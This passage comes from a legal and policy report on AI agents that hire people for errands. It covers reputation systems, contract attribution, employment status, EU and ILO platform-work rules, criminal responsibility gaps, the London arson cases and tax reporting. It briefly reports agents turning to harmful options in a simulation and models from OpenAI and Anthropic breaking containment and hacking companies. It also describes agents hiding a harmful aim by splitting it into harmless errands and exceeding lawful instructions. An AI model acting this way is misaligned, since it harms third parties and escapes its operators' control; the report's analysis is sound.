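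Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, using medians instead of averages, capping each reviewer's influence, and making influence more expensive as the money at stake grows. These changes would help, but an operator can still pay a second wallet of its own for photographs that were never taken. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money. The sums are small so far, with a median of 70 cents received by the agents on Base whose payments they could trace.

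*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that the identities are also tokens that their owners can sell. The ratings stay attached to the token, so the blockchain record can remain intact even when the operator changes.

Most of these reputation systems are meant for agents that hire other agents. Execution Market is an exception, since it supports ratings of both hirers and human workers. But QuickNode's registry page for the service shows only a few ratings of each, and the overall score excludes them.

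The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for agents to hire one another on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes an announcement of escrow for complex jobs, instant payment for simple ones, and a shared identity across both. Another report, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, describes escrow and dispute resolution as still "coming soon". *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the launch followed a trial with fifty early providers, and that people can deploy agents without a standard OKX account. That makes joining easier, but it may also make it easier to abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new identity, depending on what else OKX checks. Nobody has yet published a study of the marketplace like the one of ERC-8004.

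### Payment records and harm

Even an accurate payment record covers only part of what a worker might need from a hirer. Suppose the shopkeeper objects to the photograph and breaks the photographer's phone, or the picture turns out to have helped a burglar. The agent may have paid 500 people on time and still have nobody who will replace the phone or explain to the police what the picture was for. Escrow doesn't help either, because it only holds the $25 payment until the picture is satisfactory.

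*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that each agent should have at least one human who can answer for its actions, and that those who deal with the agent, or a mediator, should be able to identify that person. An injured worker would then have somewhere to send a claim. It may still be unclear who has to pay, since the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them might each bear some responsibility. Even so, a photographer with a broken phone is better off having been hired by a new agent with a verified link to a solvent company than by an anonymous agent with a perfect reputation score.

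## Who owes the worker wages and protection

A photographer who has sent the picture but not received the $25 needs to know who owes the money, whether labour law provides any further protection, and how to collect the payment. These questions are easy to answer for Luna's shop staff, because Andon Labs employs them. Someone who found the job in a messaging group can establish who owes the money more easily than whether labour law applies, and will find the least legal help with collecting it.

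### Why the agent's promises bind its operator

JURIST leaves open whether an agent's contract belongs to its developer, the account holder or the platform. A simpler answer is that the agent is a tool and its acts bind whoever uses it, much as a vending machine binds its owner to supply what the customer has paid for.

Since 2000, the federal E-SIGN Act (in the U.S. Code under *Electronic Records and Signatures in Commerce*) has provided that a contract does not lose its force solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the statute never explains what makes an action attributable.

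State law deals more directly with a case like the photograph. Ohio's version of a uniform act on electronic transactions, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract, including through an action the individual was free to refuse. So a photographer who accepts the agent's offer and takes the picture has probably made a contract, even if nobody at the map company reads the exchange.

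The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), fills the gap about attribution. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The two sides can agree in advance whose act an automated message is, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise, it is the act of the person who uses the system to send such messages. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefits. The map company deployed the agent, set its budget and gets the picture, so it owes the $25 rather than the firm that trained the underlying model.

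The company can't disown the agent's act just because it was unexpected. Suppose the agent loses track of its own messages and hires ten photographers for the same shop. If all ten deliver, the company owes them $250 in total, even though it needed only one picture. The Model Law includes an optional exception for acts that the company could not reasonably have expected, if the other side should have known that something was wrong. This exception could release the company from a $25,000 offer that the agent made because of a formatting error. It would not affect the ten photographers, because they had no way of knowing about each other.

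Ordinary agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, usually leads to the same result, but in more steps. A human assistant who exceeds their instructions binds the employer only if the employer gave outsiders reason to think that the assistant had authority. If the company had told its agent to pay no more than $20, a court using this approach would ask what the photographer could reasonably have believed about the agent's authority. The Model Law is better for the worker because it treats the agent as a tool, so the question of whether the agent exceeded its authority doesn't arise.

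Contract law seems to give a photographer hired through a messaging group a valid claim against whoever was using the agent, but it does not identify that person. UNCITRAL's guide states that attribution links an output to a person instead of to the system, and that checking whether a message really came from a particular person is a separate matter. A platform may at least have the hirer's account details. In a forum, the best clue to the hirer's identity is often the account that sent the payment, so a photographer who was never paid lacks that clue.

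### Control and employment status

The photographer is owed the $25 under the contract, whatever their legal status. Employment would add rights such as a minimum wage and sick pay, and often insurance against injury at work.

The difference can matter even for a small errand. Suppose the shop is a long bus ride away, so the job takes three hours and costs $5 in fares. The photographer earns $20, or $6.67 an hour. In France, where the minimum wage is about €12 an hour, an employer could not lawfully pay an employee so little, but a hirer can offer it to a self-employed worker. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

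Courts in many countries decide who is an employee largely by how much control the hirer has over when, where and how the person works. They look at what happens in practice and give little weight to a contract that calls someone a freelancer. They may also consider who supplies the equipment, who bears the risk of a loss, and whether the relationship continues from one job to the next.

In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the fully self-employed, and were therefore entitled to the minimum wage. The court emphasised five features of the drivers' arrangement with Uber, few of which apply to the photograph job.

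| Uber and its drivers | The agent and its photographer |
|---|---|
| Uber set the fares | The agent names a price, and the photographer can ask for more |
| Uber dictated the contract terms | The two sides agree on terms in the chat |
| Uber penalised drivers who turned down too many trips | The photographer can ignore the offer at no cost |
| Uber used passengers' ratings to manage how drivers worked | The agent checks one picture and may leave a rating |
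| Uber restricted contact between drivers and passengers | The agent deals with the photographer on the customer's behalf |

Later rulings elsewhere have gone in Uber's favour. JURIST reports that France's top court departed from its own earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app, and that an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the "opposite conclusion" to the British one in January 2026. These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the British case concerned an intermediate status and the French court was considering a changed version of the app. If changes to an app can alter a driver's status, the way an operator configures its AI agent could alter the status of a photographer the agent hires.

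#### Do exact instructions make an employee?

JURIST argues that hiring by agents strengthens the case for treating the worker as an employee. The more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the less room the worker has for judgment, and "a machine that cannot make exceptions" leaves very little.

This argument confuses instructions about the result with instructions about the work. A customer who orders a birthday cake can specify its flavour, its height and the spelling of the name without becoming the baker's employer. An agent that specifies the whole shopfront in the frame, with legible opening hours, is also describing the product it is buying. Current agents also make many exceptions, though perhaps only by accident, as when Luna forgot its own handbook.

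The argument is stronger if the agent supervises the walk itself. No human manager would spend an hour tracking someone's location for a $25 errand, but an agent could do it for little more than the cost of running the model. It could choose the route, demand a photo at every corner and tell the photographer when to rest. Agents make close supervision affordable in jobs that used to be too small for it, and that supervision could eventually matter more to courts than how precise the listing is.

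A single job suggests that the worker is not employed. Someone an agent hires to photograph a shop uses their own phone, can turn the job down and can work for others, and neither side has to offer or accept more work afterwards. British law can treat people who work intermittently as workers. Uber's drivers chose their own hours and still counted as workers while they were working, but they drove repeatedly for a company that set the terms. If one agent sent the same photographer to 40 shops a week for six months, and stopped offering work after a refusal, a court would have much more reason to treat the photographer as a worker.

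### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to make such cases easier to bring. According to the European Commission estimate that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. The Directive gives them a presumption of employment, which works as follows:

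1. Someone who works through a platform points to facts showing that the platform directs and controls them, as national law understands those terms.
2. The court or labour authority then presumes that they are an employee.
3. The platform can rebut the presumption, but it has to prove its case. It is in a better position to do so, because it holds the records and knows how its algorithms work.

The control test still applies, and someone who took one photograph may never get past the first step. Countries also do not have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases, though they can choose to.

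The rules on automated decisions may be more useful to people who do odd jobs, because most of these rules also cover the self-employed. A platform must tell applicants about the automated systems it uses for recruitment before the process begins. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to refuse payment, the worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. (Some self-employed traders fall under a separate EU regulation for these last points.) Workers can also take their ratings to another platform free of charge, so a photographer with 30 good jobs can keep that record when they move.

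#### Hiring without a platform

All these duties fall on "digital labour platforms". To count as one, a business must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The Directive's preamble excludes sites that only display offers or requests, so the Directive would almost certainly not cover an ordinary forum or messaging group.

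It is harder to say whether the Directive covers RentAHuman. The Directive applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, so the person who held a sign in Budapest meets the location requirement. The site also does more than display adverts, since it holds payments and rules on disputes. Coverage would still depend on its role in matching people with jobs, its use of automated systems, and whether it has a contract with the worker.

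Even if the site qualifies, the Directive does not suit it well. The Directive is aimed mainly at platforms whose own algorithms manage the workers, but on RentAHuman the software that chooses the photographer and judges the picture may belong to the customer. When a customer's agent rejects a picture, the platform could argue that it made no decision and has nothing to explain.

In some cases the operator might be a platform. Suppose a company promises to photograph any shop its customers name, and its agent finds people in messaging groups to fill the orders. The company sells a service online, organises paid work at a customer's request and uses automated decisions to do it. It could well meet the definition without a website where workers sign up, though it would still need a contract with each photographer, directly or through an intermediary. The map company is less likely to qualify,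 because it wants the pictures for itself. But the preamble accepts that a platform can be the recipient of its own service, so a lawyer for the photographer could argue that the map company qualifies too.

Outside platforms, the main European fallback is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people ask for a human to step in, and contest the result, when a decision is based solely on automated processing and affects them seriously enough. A photographer could try this after an agent rejects a picture, although the operator might reply that losing $25 is not a serious effect. Protection therefore depends a good deal on the channel through which the worker was hired. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes a similar mismatch, in which platform workers and conventional employees have different safeguards under comparable automated control.

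#### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The next day, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four had missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, the same countries except Lithuania.

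Among the other countries, Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the Directive, according to Haász. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken their labour laws, although the Directive forbids countries to use it as grounds for reducing existing rights.

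The delay directly affects workers, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does so. A photographer in Berlin, for example, cannot yet use the new presumption against a platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but the money does not go to the people who went without protection. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

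### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers businesses that use automated decision-making to organise "and/or" facilitate paid work. The word "facilitate" makes this definition wider than the European one, so a site like RentAHuman would find it harder to argue that it only introduces people to each other. Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that platform workers receive the money they are owed on time and in full, whether or not they are employees. They must also require platforms to offer a review, with appropriate human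 involvement, when an automated decision leaves a worker unpaid. The text does not mention AI, but eTrade for all explains that the rules on automated systems cover systems that incorporate AI.

The convention also applies to workers in the "informal economy", meaning people who work without registration or formal status, but only if they work through a digital labour platform. It does not cover a photographer whom an agent hires directly in a messaging group, unless the operator itself counts as the platform.

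For now, no platform worker can rely on the convention. It comes into force twelve months after two countries ratify it, which can't be before June 2027. Even then, it will apply only in countries that have ratified it, and those countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they see substantial problems with covering them.

### Telling workers that they face an AI

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and a worker who doesn't know that a program rejected their picture is unlikely to ask for a human to review it. The European and ILO rules would require platforms to disclose their automated systems before anyone starts work, but neither set of rules places the same duty on an operator that recruits people directly and is not a platform.

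Some other laws go further on disclosure. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the United States, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. That law would help shop staff like Luna's more than a freelance photographer, whose hirer is probably not an employer. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves disclosure rules to each country.

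A message saying "I am an AI" does not give the operator's name and address, which an unpaid worker needs most. Few disclosure rules were written for AI agents that hire without naming their operator, because applicants normally know which company they are applying to.

### Collecting $25

A worker can have a valid contract with a known company and still not find the claim worth pursuing. If the photographer has an even chance of collecting the $25 owed, the claim is worth $12.50, and a court fee or an afternoon away from other work could easily use that up. If 500 unpaid photographers act together, they are owed $12,500, which is worth pursuing. The Directive's preamble recommends collective claims for this reason, and the Directive requires platforms to provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another. But photographers whom an agent finds in 50 separate groups may never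 learn of one another.

A worker's claim is harder to pursue when the operator is in another country. Under the ILO convention, the law of the country where the work takes place should preferably govern the terms of that work. A photographer in Porto would then not need to learn Delaware law, but a Portuguese judgment is still of little use against an operator with no money or property in Portugal.

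Some people can't receive payment even when the hirer wants to pay. The lawyer writing in JURIST signed up to RentAHuman from Iran and found that its listings were not available in his country. He argues that the people who would gain most from cross-border errands, including those in sanctioned countries or places with limited banking, are the most likely to be unable to receive payment.

Public authorities can pursue cases that no individual would. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spain is seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo for treating its couriers as freelancers, and that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Both companies are large and easy to find, but smaller businesses can attract inspectors too. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched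 an AI-run vending machine*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company's café in Stockholm passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Those inspectors could visit the café and hold the company to its duties. If an agent in a messaging group fails to pay, an inspector would act only if someone complained about a sum as small as $25, and would have to start with a username.

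## Who is responsible when the task causes harm

Suppose the photograph of the shopfront reaches a burglar, who uses it to break in that night. The photographer has been paid the $25, but the shopkeeper has lost stock and can't use contract law, having no contract with the photographer, the agent or the operator. That leaves criminal law to punish those responsible and negligence law to compensate the shopkeeper. Both usually depend on what each person in the chain knew, intended or should have foreseen.

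If an agent's operator commits a burglary using a picture the agent hired someone to take, the operator is guilty and the photographer almost certainly isn't. It is harder to say who is responsible if the operator wanted the picture for an innocent reason, or if nobody can find the operator.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap exists when no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility, such as control and foresight. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts, he started from the usual rule that manufacturers answer for defects in their products. That rule makes sense if the manufacturer can control what the product does. A machine that learns to act in ways its maker could not foresee undermines the rule, and society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

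The problem of many hands comes from business ethics. It arises when dozens of people contributed to something that went wrong at a company and outsiders can't tell which of them is to blame. Suppose any of five employees at the map company could have typed the instruction that led to the burglary. One of them did it on purpose, but investigators can't tell which.

Better records could solve the problem of many hands by showing who typed the instruction. They would not close a responsibility gap, because a complete log might show only that nobody intended or foresaw the harm. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* presents many hands as another way to think about the gap, but the two are better kept apart, since some of its scenarios lack a culprit and others lack only the evidence to identify one.

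### How a crime could have no culprit

Krook's argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can split a goal into tasks and pay people to do the physical ones.
2. Those people may not know that their tasks add up to a crime, so they may lack the guilty mind that most serious offences require.
3. The agent has no guilty mind in law either, because it is not a legal person.
4. The user who gave the agent its goal may not have intended or foreseen the crime.
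5. The developer may not have foreseen it.
6. A crime can therefore happen for which nobody is guilty.

Krook supports the first premise with the example of RentAHuman. The paper wrongly dates the site to 2025 and names the wrong founder, but these errors don't affect the argument.

For the third premise, Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." English courts can convict a person as an accessory for encouragement that slight, but the judge in Chail's case did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

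The other premises may or may not hold in a given case, and Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios to test them.

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent builds a pyramid scheme. It hires people on a freelance site to set up a company and organise meetings, and writes a fringe religion to inspire the members. The user didn't want anything illegal and is shocked.

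In the second case, the user is anonymous. Without the user's instruction, nobody can tell whether the agent followed a criminal instruction or exceeded a lawful one. The worker may be the only person the police can name, and Krook warns that this would give the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

In the third scenario, a team of agents recruits other agents, which hire the workers. The original instruction may be so remote from the crime that the user could not have foreseen it, and the agents may run on models from several companies.

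| Scenario | User | Developer | Worker | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not guilty, without intent | Not guilty, without foresight | Depends on knowledge | Possibly any guilty person |
| The user is anonymous | May be guilty, but nobody can find them | Unlikely to be guilty | Depends on knowledge | The user's name and instructions |
| A team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely to be guilty | Depends on knowledge | Evidence, a guilty person, or both |

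Krook also considers a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safety limits and a group of users acting together. Across all five scenarios, with four parties in each, Krook finds clear liability in one of the 20 outcomes, possible liability in ten and no liability in nine.

This count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine are the agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario. One party's innocence also doesn't prevent another from being punished. Each scenario needs only one liable person for someone to be held responsible, and only the first clearly risks having none.

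Even there, the fourth premise is getting weaker. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of simulated businesses and told them to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. The available options for recovering were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. A simulation can't establish how often this would happen in real businesses. But once results like these are public, an operator who gives an agent a budget and a one-line order to make money will find it harder to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

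### The innocent agent

Criminal law has long called a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an "innocent agent". In this report, that agent is the human worker, not the AI. The worker is not guilty, and the person who used them is guilty as if they had committed the act themselves.

Krook illustrates the rule with an old English case. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. It did not convict his wife, who had passed on the apple without knowing it was poisoned.

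The photographer whose picture helps a burglar is in much the same position as the wife. If the burglar ordered the picture through an agent, the burglar is guilty rather than the photographer, just as if no software had been involved. But in Krook's first scenario, the user is innocent too, so the guilt would fall on the program, which nobody can prosecute.

The rule protects only workers who really don't know what they are helping to do. To convict someone of helping with a crime, an English court must find that they knew its "essential matters", and Krook notes that deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. A worker can also be guilty even if whoever gave the order cannot be held liable, so someone who could see that the job was a crime has no defence in saying that an AI told them to do it.

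### One harmful aim, many harmless errands

JURIST describes how an agent might keep workers ignorant in this way. In its example, someone wants to learn a private individual's daily routine. The agent splits this into small errands and gives each to a different stranger, who reports one ordinary fact. No worker follows anyone or sees the other reports.

| Participant | What they know | Likely position |
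|---|---|---|
| The person who gave the instruction | The aim and the finished picture | Guilty, if the aim is criminal |
| Each worker | One errand and one fact | Innocent, unless the errand itself looked wrong |
| The platform, if there is one | Potentially all the listings, if one account posted them | Depends on what it noticed or should have noticed |
| The developer | That people could misuse the model | Depends on its precautions |

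JURIST asks whom a prosecutor could hold responsible, and considers the agent, the workers and the platform. The obvious answer is the person who wanted the information, who had the intent and received the results, so this case has no responsibility gap. Dividing the job into errands mainly makes it harder to detect. If the errands are all listed on one platform, someone can compare them, but if they are scattered across messaging groups, each looks like a stranger's slightly odd request.

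A worker can't tell much about whether a task is harmful from how odd the request is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes a RentAHuman listing in which an agent wanted someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. A worker who refused every odd request on that site would have few tasks left. A few listings there did raise security concerns, but many of those looked more ordinary than the Pepsi request.

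JURIST's second worry is closer to a real gap. An agent with a broad and lawful goal may write an unlawful instruction that its operator never saw and could not have predicted. For example, a debt collector might ask an agent to find out whether a customer has moved, and the agent might hire strangers to watch the customer's family. JURIST calls this problem new because earlier tools did not routinely generate instructions that their operators couldn't foresee. That may be true of tools, but human assistants have always been able to give such instructions, and their employers have often had to pay for the damage.

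### When human handlers recruited strangers

There is no recorded case yet of a worker being prosecuted for a crime that an AI agent organised. But people have used messaging apps to hire strangers to commit crimes, and two London trials over such schemes show how a court treats those who didn't know what the job was for.

#### The Leyton warehouse

On 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The damage came to about £1.3 million, according to the judge's remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). The Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation tied to the Russian state, had commissioned the attack through accounts on Telegram.

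| Person | Part in the fire | Knew whom it was for? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handlers on Telegram | Ordered it | Yes | Never caught |
| Dylan Earl | Accepted the job and organised it | Yes | 17 years in custody, including 8 for another plot and drug dealing |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Only afterwards | 12 years, including 3 for agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service |
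| Nii Mensah | Recruited others and filmed the fire | Only afterwards | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | Only afterwards | 8 years, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Came along and found a driver | Only afterwards | 7 years |
| The driver | Drove the car | The jury did not find that he knowingly took part | Acquitted |

A sixth man, Ashton Evans, received nine years in custody for drug dealing and for failing to tell the police what he knew about the attacks. According to the CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023.

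The promised sums were far above $25 but still small compared with the damage. Mensah told a probation officer that he had been offered £20,000, and the judge found no evidence that he ever received it. Earl said he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The handlers criticised the work and apparently refused to pay the full fee, so the men who set the fire had the same problem as other workers who do the job before being paid.

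The defendants' lawyers argued that ignorance of the purpose should count in their favour. The judge, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, accepted that they had not known it but found that the fire's connection to terrorism still made the offence more serious. She compared them to a thief paid to steal a locked case. The theft is worse if the case holds medicine for a gravely ill patient than if it holds a sandwich, even though the thief doesn't know what is inside. She increased the sentences only moderately for the terrorist connection, and said that a defendant's lack of knowledge would reduce its effect.

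The comparison doesn't extend to the photographer. The thief and the men at the warehouse knew they were committing a crime and were wrong only about how serious it was. The photographer thinks the whole job is lawful, so there is no lesser offence that a court could treat as a more serious one.

#### The fires in north London

In May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych set fire to a car and the front doors of two houses linked to Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. A Telegram contact known as "EL Money" had offered to pay him. The Moscow Times' *You attacked the home of a very high ranking individual* reports that the contact began with jobs such as putting up posters, then offered £500 for spray-painting a car and £2,000 for burning one. An online acquaintance warned Lavrynovych that there must be a catch.

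According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared whose car it was. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting UK PM Starmer’s property on fire* (2026) reports that the jury cleared him of intending to endanger life but convicted him of being reckless about whether life would be endangered. He was sentenced to seven years. Stanislav Carpiuc, who helped to recruit an assistant and tried to collect the money, was sentenced to two years, though nobody had promised him more than £100.

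The assistant, Petro Pochynok, had agreed to help without knowing what the task was. When he realised, he stopped filming after two seconds and ran off. The jury acquitted him. Of the people in these cases, he and the driver in Leyton come closest to the unwitting worker in Krook's scenarios, and the criminal courts convicted neither of them.

The handler, known as EL Money, escaped "public blame or punishment" (Burrows, 2026, *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*). Prosecutors told the jury that it did not need to decide who EL Money was. The BBC found evidence pointing to a young Russian diplomat (BBC News, 2026, *Russia was behind arson attacks targeting PM, BBC reveals*), but London's head of counter-terrorism policing said there was no evidence that Russia was behind the fires (Hit 96.7, *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting on fire houses*). No court has tested the BBC's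 evidence.

#### If software had done the recruiting

Krook's anonymous user is therefore an existing problem, since handlers already stay abroad and out of reach while the people they recruit go to prison. An agent could make this cheaper, and it could also remove the need for somebody like Earl.

Earl, who lived in Leicestershire, knew the purpose of the Leyton fire. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* reports that police arrested him first and extracted 5,702 instant messages from his phone, which revealed his contact with Wagner and the plan for further attacks. If software had done Earl's job, the police might still have traced the men in the car through camera footage, but they might not have found anyone in Britain who knew why the warehouse was burned.

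An agent's instructions and messages can survive as logs, which might be useful evidence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a US case as precedent for courts ordering the preservation of such logs. This works if a company runs the model and keeps its records, but it is much less promising if the operator runs an open model on a private computer.

### Krook's reforms

Krook rejects punishing the agent. A user could open a new session and commit the same crime again, while punishing the whole model would penalise everyone else who uses it. The identifiers that researchers propose for agents solve this problem only if they lead back to a person.

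The paper instead proposes changes for the people around the agent. Several involve strict liability, which makes someone responsible for a harm even without proof that they intended it or were careless.

- Users would face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safety limits.
- Workers would face the same strict liability, according to the introduction and conclusion. The section on workers argues for something milder, in which they must know the essentials of the crime and may come to owe a duty of reasonable care.
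- Developers would face strict liability for harm to society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers do for pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems, so that poor testing might show recklessness even if no single employee was reckless.

#### Users and developers

The case for strict liability is strongest for the users who operate the agent. They choose the goal and the budget, can limit what the agent may ask of strangers, and benefit if the work goes well. Krook compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be liable under English law for its escape even without having been careless.

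As Krook admits, the comparison makes liability depend on foreseeability again. If an agent has never misbehaved before, its keeper has no reason to think it dangerous. Strict liability for "common knowledge" risks is therefore less strict than it sounds. Its main effect would be to make operators pay for harm when they knew of a risk and took sensible precautions that failed, which negligence law would not do.

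Krook recognises that the offence of bypassing safety limits could criminalise researchers who test a model by trying to break it. The offence would also not cover a criminal who uses an open model with no limits to bypass. Making developers strictly liable for harm to society as a whole would not help an individual victim, such as a shopkeeper who is burgled.

#### A worker paid $25

The photographer from earlier puts $15 of effort into a $25 job and so comes out $10 ahead. Suppose strict liability carries a $5,000 fine if the picture is later used in a crime. The job stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 500, because $5,000 ÷ 500 is $10. The photographer has no way to estimate that chance, because an honest map company and a burglar can send the same message.

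Strict liability can still be useful when it makes people more careful. For example, it can lead a chemical plant to buy better valves. But the photographer can do little except ask what the picture is for, and a dishonest agent will invent an answer. Cautious people would turn down the work, leaving it to those who need the money badly or don't think about the law. The handlers in the London cases had no trouble finding people like that.

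One argument for holding workers strictly liable is that, in the divided-errands case, a worker may be the only human who sees a given task before it happens, so their refusal could be the last safeguard. Strict liability is also simple to enforce, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the worker was thinking when they read a short message. But the easiest person to convict would then be the photographer, who knew the least and can be traced through a phone number, a payment account and perhaps a verified profile.

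Krook's milder proposal, a duty of reasonable care, is fairer. It could require workers to stop when the task itself is suspicious, as in Krook's example of a request to accept a huge transfer of money. A request to lend one's identity or start a fire is at least as suspicious. Photographing a shop from the pavement isn't suspicious in itself, so a worker who accepts that task shouldn't need to investigate the customer. Compensation also suits a breach of this duty better than criminal punishment does, because people shouldn't get a criminal record for a moment's carelessness on a $25 errand.

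### What existing law already covers

Many of Krook's cases don't need new law. Recklessness covers people who take a serious risk without caring what happens, and it was enough to convict Lavrynovych. It could also apply to an operator who sees an agent sending strangers on dangerous errands and lets it continue.

A US appeals court took a similar position on computer crime. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's ruling that an AI agent can't violate the federal hacking law, but the person who uses it might.

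Negligence covers operators who should have known better. A common test compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the chance of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Skipping the precaution is negligent if:

*P* × *L* > *B*

Suppose it costs the operator $2 to have a person read each task before the agent sends it out. If one unread task in 5,000 leads to a $20,000 loss, the expected harm is $4 a task, and the operator is negligent for not checking. If the rate is one in 50,000, the expected harm is 40 cents, so skipping the check is reasonable and the person harmed bears the loss. The best argument for strict liability is that it would make the operator pay in both cases.

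Krook also mentions the formula, but treats it as weighing the risk against the usefulness of AI, and worries that developers will cite enormous benefits such as a cure for cancer. On the usual reading, those benefits matter only if the precaution would sacrifice them, and having someone read the errands would not delay a cure.

Developers can also be sued under product liability if the agent was defective. They can resist that claim by showing that a user altered the product, for instance by deliberately breaking its safety limits. They can defend a negligence claim by showing that they followed responsible professional practice, as long as that practice is logically defensible.

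These rules still leave some victims without a remedy. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies, and that the law doesn't make clear who is liable. Even though both firms are easy to identify, a prosecutor would need to show that a person had the required state of mind, and a victim who sues for negligence would need to show that the firm should have foreseen the harm. The rule that binds an operator to its agent's contracts doesn't settle either point.

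In criminal law, such a gap may sometimes be acceptable. If an operator took every sensible precaution and an agent did something nobody could have predicted, imprisoning the operator would punish them for bad luck. The shopkeeper mostly wants the stock replaced, and a rule requiring the operator to pay, backed by insurance, could achieve that without a criminal conviction.

No such rule helps if the operator is hidden. Under strict liability, the shopkeeper doesn't have to prove what a person was thinking, but must still know whom to sue. If the agent hired through a messaging group and its operator used an untraceable account, the police may have only the photographer's name.

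## What tax authorities can see of small online payments

Tax authorities learn about most income from reports by employers, banks or platforms. When an AI agent hires someone through a messaging group and pays them directly, there may be nobody with a duty to report the payment. No inspector will go looking for a single $25 payment without a specific reason.

### Taxable, reportable and recorded income

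The $25 payment raises three separate questions: whether the photographer owes tax on it, whether anyone has to report it, and whether it leaves a record. People often confuse them, most commonly by assuming that income is tax-free if no official form arrives.

The IRS, the US federal tax authority, tells people who use payment apps that all income is taxable, whatever the amount, unless a law exempts it. This includes cash and income that does not appear on any form.

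Income is reportable if someone other than the worker has to tell the tax authority about it. This duty usually begins at a reporting threshold, which spares payers and platforms the paperwork for small sums but doesn't change what the worker owes.

Income is recorded if evidence of it exists somewhere, such as a bank statement or a chat message agreeing on the price. Tax authorities don't receive most of this evidence automatically, but they can often demand it in an audit.

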